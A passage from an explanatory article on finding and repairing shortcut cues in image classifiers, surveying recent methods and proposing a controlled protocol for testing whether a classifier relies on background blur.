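where z₁ and z₂ are the standardised remainders for that cell. A similar comparison with the reference model gives a map of the regions that support the intended task. Finally, the method describes each picture's pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, the shortcut groups. An earlier method from the same team averaged over the whole dataset, which could hide a cue that appears in only some pictures.

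A region can appear on a shortcut map because both models rank it lower than expected. A cell with remainders of 1.2 and 1.0 contributes 1.2, but a cell with −0.8 and −1.0 also makes a positive contribution, of 0.8. Achara and colleagues warn that a positive contribution does not prove that the region causes the prediction.

They tested the method on faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue slides and skin lesions, after making an attribute strongly predictive of the label in each training set. They measured each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. The model got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten faces most typical of one group. Nine of those ten were men and eight were blond.

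They also masked an eighth of each picture and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the results for birds, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without a mask | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.1% | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Transformer | 81.4% | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 |

The task maps clearly found regions that the models needed. The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker, because masking the regions they highlighted slightly widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background. This may be because masking an eighth of the picture leaves plenty of background visible.

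Weakening the network's internal activity in shortcut regions and strengthening it in task regions worked better. In the transformer, repeating these changes narrowed the gap for birds from 41.6 points to 23.9. The reference model's gap was about 6 points, so much of the dependence on the shortcut probably remained.

Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably narrow the gap for tissue slides and skin lesions. Achara and colleagues suggest that cues such as staining and texture are spread through the picture and hard to isolate by location. The same would apply to blur. A developer would have to label pictures as blurred or sharp before using this method to look for a bokeh cue.

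### Removing patches instead of covering them

When a developer covers part of a picture with grey, the classifier may respond to the grey as well as to the missing information. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues avoid this in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2026) by removing image patches altogether. A transformer can process any number of patch tokens, so nothing has to fill the gap.

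Their method takes a correctly classified picture and a box drawn around the object. The transformer they used splits a picture into 196 tokens. The method removes one token at a time and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls, which is that token's influence. Two ratios then compare the scenery with the object:

A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside

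M-TSI = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside

Suppose the tokens outside the box have an average influence of 0.001 and those inside have an average of 0.004. The A-TSI is 0.25, which suggests that the model relies mainly on the object. But if a watermark token has an influence of 0.12 and no object token exceeds 0.04, the M-TSI is 3, which indicates a small, strong cue that doesn't show up in the average.

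Kang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet validation pictures. Transformers with the same design differed substantially in how much they relied on the area outside the box, depending on their training. In some classes, several models relied strongly on that area for many pictures. Common sources of this reliance included watermarks and background objects. The researchers also applied the method to a classifier of invasive breast masses.

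The box only approximates the core features. A high ratio may result from a wrong label or a second relevant object in the picture. The ratios are also hard to interpret if removing object tokens raises the confidence as often as it lowers it, because the average inside the box can then be close to zero or negative.

Removing single tokens is a poor way to test for blur. If a hundred tokens show the same blurred hedge, removing one may have almost no effect because the other 99 still carry the cue. Removing them all would be a stronger test, but it would remove the hedge's colour and shape along with its blur.

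### Describing cues in words

Some developers can only send pictures to a classifier and read its output probabilities, for example because another company runs it. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that works in this situation without training pictures or access to the network's weights.

UNBOX starts with a short text description, which an image generator turns into a picture. The classifier then scores the picture for the chosen class. A program compares the score with a running average of earlier scores to check whether the description is improving, and with a target to decide how large the next change should be. One language model suggests changes, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words. The loop repeats many times, keeping the descriptions and words that scored best. UNBOX then outputs a ranked list of words for the class, which may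 include scenery as well as the object.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ImageNet, a collection of celebrity faces and the dataset of birds on land and water. They compared the words it produced with the class names and captions of training pictures, and used the words to find groups of pictures on which the classifiers did badly. UNBOX was competitive with methods that have access to the network's internals.

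A result such as "blurred background" for "beetle" would be a useful lead, but the method could miss it because an image generator may blur the background behind beetles by default. The blur would then raise the score from the start without appearing in the description. Someone who already suspects blur could test for it by requesting the same beetle with a sharp background and comparing the scores.

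Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in vision-language models that rank pictures by how well they match a text query. The input is a set of pictures of one kind of thing, such as people, and a query. One program writes a caption for every picture, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention. SPELUNKA then calculates, for each of these,

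difference = share of top-ranked pictures that mention it − share of all pictures that mention it

To rule out chance, it repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

When the query was "person", smiling faces were 12.3 percentage points more common among one model's top-ranked pictures than in the whole dataset. Across several models, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in a second collection of faces. The features SPELUNKA found predicted which pictures a model would rank highly, with an average AUROC of 0.93. SPELUNKA also recovered associations that the researchers had planted, including one with greyscale pictures, so it can find a cue that covers the whole picture if the captions mention it.

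Captions don't have to be perfect. If they mention a feature in a share a of the pictures that have it, and wrongly in a share b of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

Parent and colleagues point out that the direction of a difference stays correct as long as captions mention a feature more often when it is present than when it is absent. But if captions mention background blur in only 5% of the pictures that have it and 1% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points in how common blur is would shrink to 0.8, well below the 5 points the researchers normally required before reporting an association.

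The formula also assumes that captions are equally reliable for high-ranked and low-ranked pictures. If half the people in both groups are smiling, but the captions mention 80% of smiles in the high-ranked pictures and only 60% in the others, smiling will seem 10 points more common among the high-ranked ones. Even a real difference is only a correlation, since smiling faces may also be larger or better lit.

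### Adding, removing and isolating the cue

Comparing existing photographs can easily lead researchers to blame the wrong feature. Both classifiers in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles. For the neural network, the more likely explanation was the distinctive pose of a horse in mid-jump, because the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider but not the hurdle. Removing the hurdle and leaving the horse unchanged would test this more directly.

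Three edits together give strong evidence that a classifier relies on a cue:

- Add the cue to pictures of other classes, and check whether the score for the suspected class rises.
- Remove it from pictures of that class, and check whether the score falls.
- Show it without the object, and check whether it still favours that class.

The first two edits confirmed that the classifier used the horse tag as a cue. The third tests whether the cue is enough on its own to produce the prediction, though a cue that fails this test can still change the prediction when the image is unclear.

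Every edit needs a control, because the editing itself can affect the classifier. In Achara and colleagues' bird experiment, masking random regions lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 9 points. A researcher who masked only the suspected region might have attributed a similar loss to the cue. ImageNet-9 handles this by comparing pasted objects with other pasted objects. For a tag, a good control is a mark of the same size and brightness, placed in the same corner, that was never associated with the class.

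### A protocol for bokeh

Testing a background blur cue requires more controls than testing a tag, because blurring also removes scenery and can change the object's edges. The protocol proposed below would separate these effects.

The researcher first cuts out an object that is in focus throughout and fills the hole it leaves in the background. Otherwise, blurring would spread the object's colours into the background and form a halo. The researcher then blurs the filled background of a 224-pixel-wide picture with discs of 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 pixels, and pastes the same object onto each version. The unblurred version is also made by cutting and pasting, so all five have the same seams. They should also have the same average brightness and file format.

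The main measurement compares two classes that are not in the picture, one usually photographed against soft backgrounds and one against sharp backgrounds. For a picture of a bicycle, these could be "beetle" and "truck":

shift = (S_beetle − S_truck with blur) − (S_beetle − S_truck without blur)

Suppose blurring raises the "beetle" score from 2.0 to 2.4 and lowers the "truck" score from 2.5 to 2.2. The "beetle" score minus the "truck" score then rises from −0.5 to 0.2, a shift of 0.7. If the classifier uses softmax to convert scores to probabilities, this shift multiplies the odds of "beetle" relative to "truck" by e^0.7, or about 2. The classifier may still answer "bicycle" both before and after blurring, in which case a test that counts only correct answers would miss the effect.

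The background may favour one of the two classes. A street makes "truck" more likely, so blurring it could lower the "truck" score just by hiding the street. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with a hedge, which favours "beetle".

| Edit to the bicycle picture | If blur is a cue for "beetle" | If only the scenery matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blur a street behind it | "Beetle" gains on "truck" | "Beetle" gains on "truck" |
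| Blur a hedge behind it | "Beetle" gains on "truck" | "Beetle" loses to "truck" |
| Blur the bicycle and keep the background sharp | Little change | Little change |

The researcher can separate the two explanations with the hedge pictures, but not with the street pictures alone. If a classifier uses both cues, they will partly cancel in the hedge pictures, so the researcher should average the shift over many backgrounds, half of which favour each class. A rise in "beetle" when only the bicycle is blurred would suggest that the classifier responds to blur anywhere in the picture, or to damage from the edit. Blurring the whole picture is a further check. Backgrounds of smooth walls in focus can show whether the cue is bokeh or just a lack of detail.

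To remove the cue, the researcher needs beetle photographs with sharp backgrounds. Sharpening software can't restore the lost detail and may add bright outlines or invented leaves. Instead, the researcher can make two versions of each beetle image, replacing the out-of-focus hedge with a sharp photograph of a similar hedge in one and a blurred copy of that photograph in the other. Both backgrounds are replacements, so the two versions differ mainly in blur.

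A more natural version uses a tripod to photograph the same scene at f/1.8 and f/16, with a longer exposure at f/16 to keep the brightness equal. Parts of the object may be out of focus at f/1.8, so the researcher should paste the object from the f/16 picture into both. A smaller set of unedited pairs would show whether the pasting matters.

The last set of pictures shows only streets and hedges, with no object, at each level of blur. If blur still raises the score for "beetle" relative to "truck", the effect doesn't require the object.

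Before looking at any scores, the researcher should choose the classes from camera metadata and decide how large a shift would matter. Blur is the best explanation if the shift grows with the disc size, has the same direction across different objects, and is much smaller in the controls. To find out how often blur matters in practice, the researcher would then count how many ordinary beetle photographs change label when the background becomes sharp.

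### Comparing repairs when data are scarce

Another way to test a suspected cue is to remove the classifier's dependence on it. If the cue causes certain errors, this repair should correct them. One such repair, SpuFix, reduces a harmful component's effect on the class score.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods from research communities that rarely cite each other. Most need group labels for at least some of the pictures. A group label gives the combination of class and cue, such as "beetle with a sharp background".

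| Method | How it changes the classifier | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains mainly on the group with the highest error | Yes |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a small, balanced set | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the internal activity | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | Yes |
| CFKD | Retrains with edited pictures that counter the correlation | No |

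Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes small changes to a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. Suppose sharpening the blurred hedge behind a beetle changes the prediction. The edited picture still shows a beetle, so training the classifier on it with that label can teach it to ignore the blur.

The researchers used artificial and real pictures, with very little data and an extremely strong correlation between cue and label. The correlation was also present in the validation pictures, which developers use to choose settings. Delzer and Bender ran two tests of each method that needs group labels, one with the true group labels and one with labels from SpRAy.

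The methods that use explanations of the model (the two ClArC methods and CFKD) generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. SpRAy had difficulty with complex cues and very small groups, so the methods that depended on its labels would be hard to use in practice. The comparison may understate how well Group DRO works, because the researchers applied it to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training.

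They also found that choosing settings was unreliable because the validation sets contained very few pictures that broke the correlation. Suppose a set has only two such pictures, and a repaired model is right on 70% of pictures like them. It will get both right 49% of the time, one right 42% of the time and neither right 9% of the time. So a developer could easily reject a good repair or choose a bad one.

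### Editing one layer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repair a classifier by changing the weights of one layer. They start with a picture that contains the cue and a cleaned copy. The aim is to make the layer respond to the first as it already responds to the second. The edit has the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

W is the layer's weight matrix, k is the layer's input for the picture with the cue, and C summarises the inputs the layer normally receives. The method calculates Λ so that the new weights give the desired response.

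Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for the beetle and one for a tag, with weights of 1 and 2. A picture with both has k = (1, 1) and gets a response of 3, while its cleaned copy has k = (1, 0) and gets 1. An edit that ignored C would lower both weights by 1, to 0 and 1. The picture with the tag would then get the desired response of 1, but the cleaned copy would get 0.

If the usual inputs are nine clean beetle pictures and one with a tag, C⁻¹k is (0, 1), so the edit changes only the tag's weight. The new weights are 1 and 0, and the clean and tagged pictures both get a response of 1.

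The best layer to edit varies, so Yang and colleagues choose one using integrated gradients, with the picture containing the cue as the reference image and the cleaned picture as the input. Each layer's attributions add up to the same change in the output, so the layers can be compared. They pick the layer where the attributions suggest that an edit would have the largest effect.

They tested this on hidden triggers planted in training data, spurious correlations and uninformative artefacts, and on a collection of skin lesion pictures. It worked with as few as one cleaned picture. That is promising for tags, which are easy to erase, but a cleaned copy of a blurred photograph would need a realistic sharp background. A single pair of original and cleaned pictures could also teach the network to ignore the blur in that particular background rather than background blur in general.

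### Why a cleaner map doesn't prove a repair

Yang and colleagues illustrate a successful repair with attribution maps that highlight the object again, along with the model's confidence in the correct label. The confidence is better evidence because it shows that the model's behaviour on that picture changed, whereas a map can look right while the model still uses the cue.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* describes a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its saliency maps highlight the face and body, as they might for a classifier that works properly. In another example, half of the cat images in the training data had a watermark. The model misclassified many cat images without one, but few of its saliency maps for those images highlighted the place where the watermark would have been. A developer who saw either set of maps after trying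 to fix the model might have concluded that the fix had worked.

Some repairs train directly on the map by penalising high attributions outside the object. This can remove the highlight without removing the dependence. Suppose a tag with strength t contributes

S = 2(3t² − 2t³)

to the score, where t is 0 when the tag is absent and 1 when it is fully visible. The slope is 12t(1 − t), which is zero in both cases. A gradient map will therefore leave the tag blank whether or not it is present, yet removing the tag lowers the score by 2. Integrated gradients with a tag-free reference would reveal this particular dependence, but they have blind spots of their own, including the blurred background in the earlier two-pixel example.

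To show that a repair has worked, a developer needs to repeat the edits that established the problem, using pictures not used in the repair. *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen et al., 2025) describes a related method, which alters a picture to change one classifier's output and measures how other classifiers' outputs change. If an alteration that affects a background classifier also affects a bird classifier, the two probably share a cue. Cohen et al. used this method to detect a reduction in spurious correlations after several kinds of robust training, including Group DRO.

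For bokeh, the developer would measure the shift again at every level of blur, on new objects and backgrounds. The shift should be close to zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters. The test should include blur from real lenses and from phone software, because a network can learn to ignore one kind and still respond to the other. Accuracy on beetles with sharp backgrounds should also rise without falling much on other images, because a classifier that ignored the whole picture would also pass the blur test.
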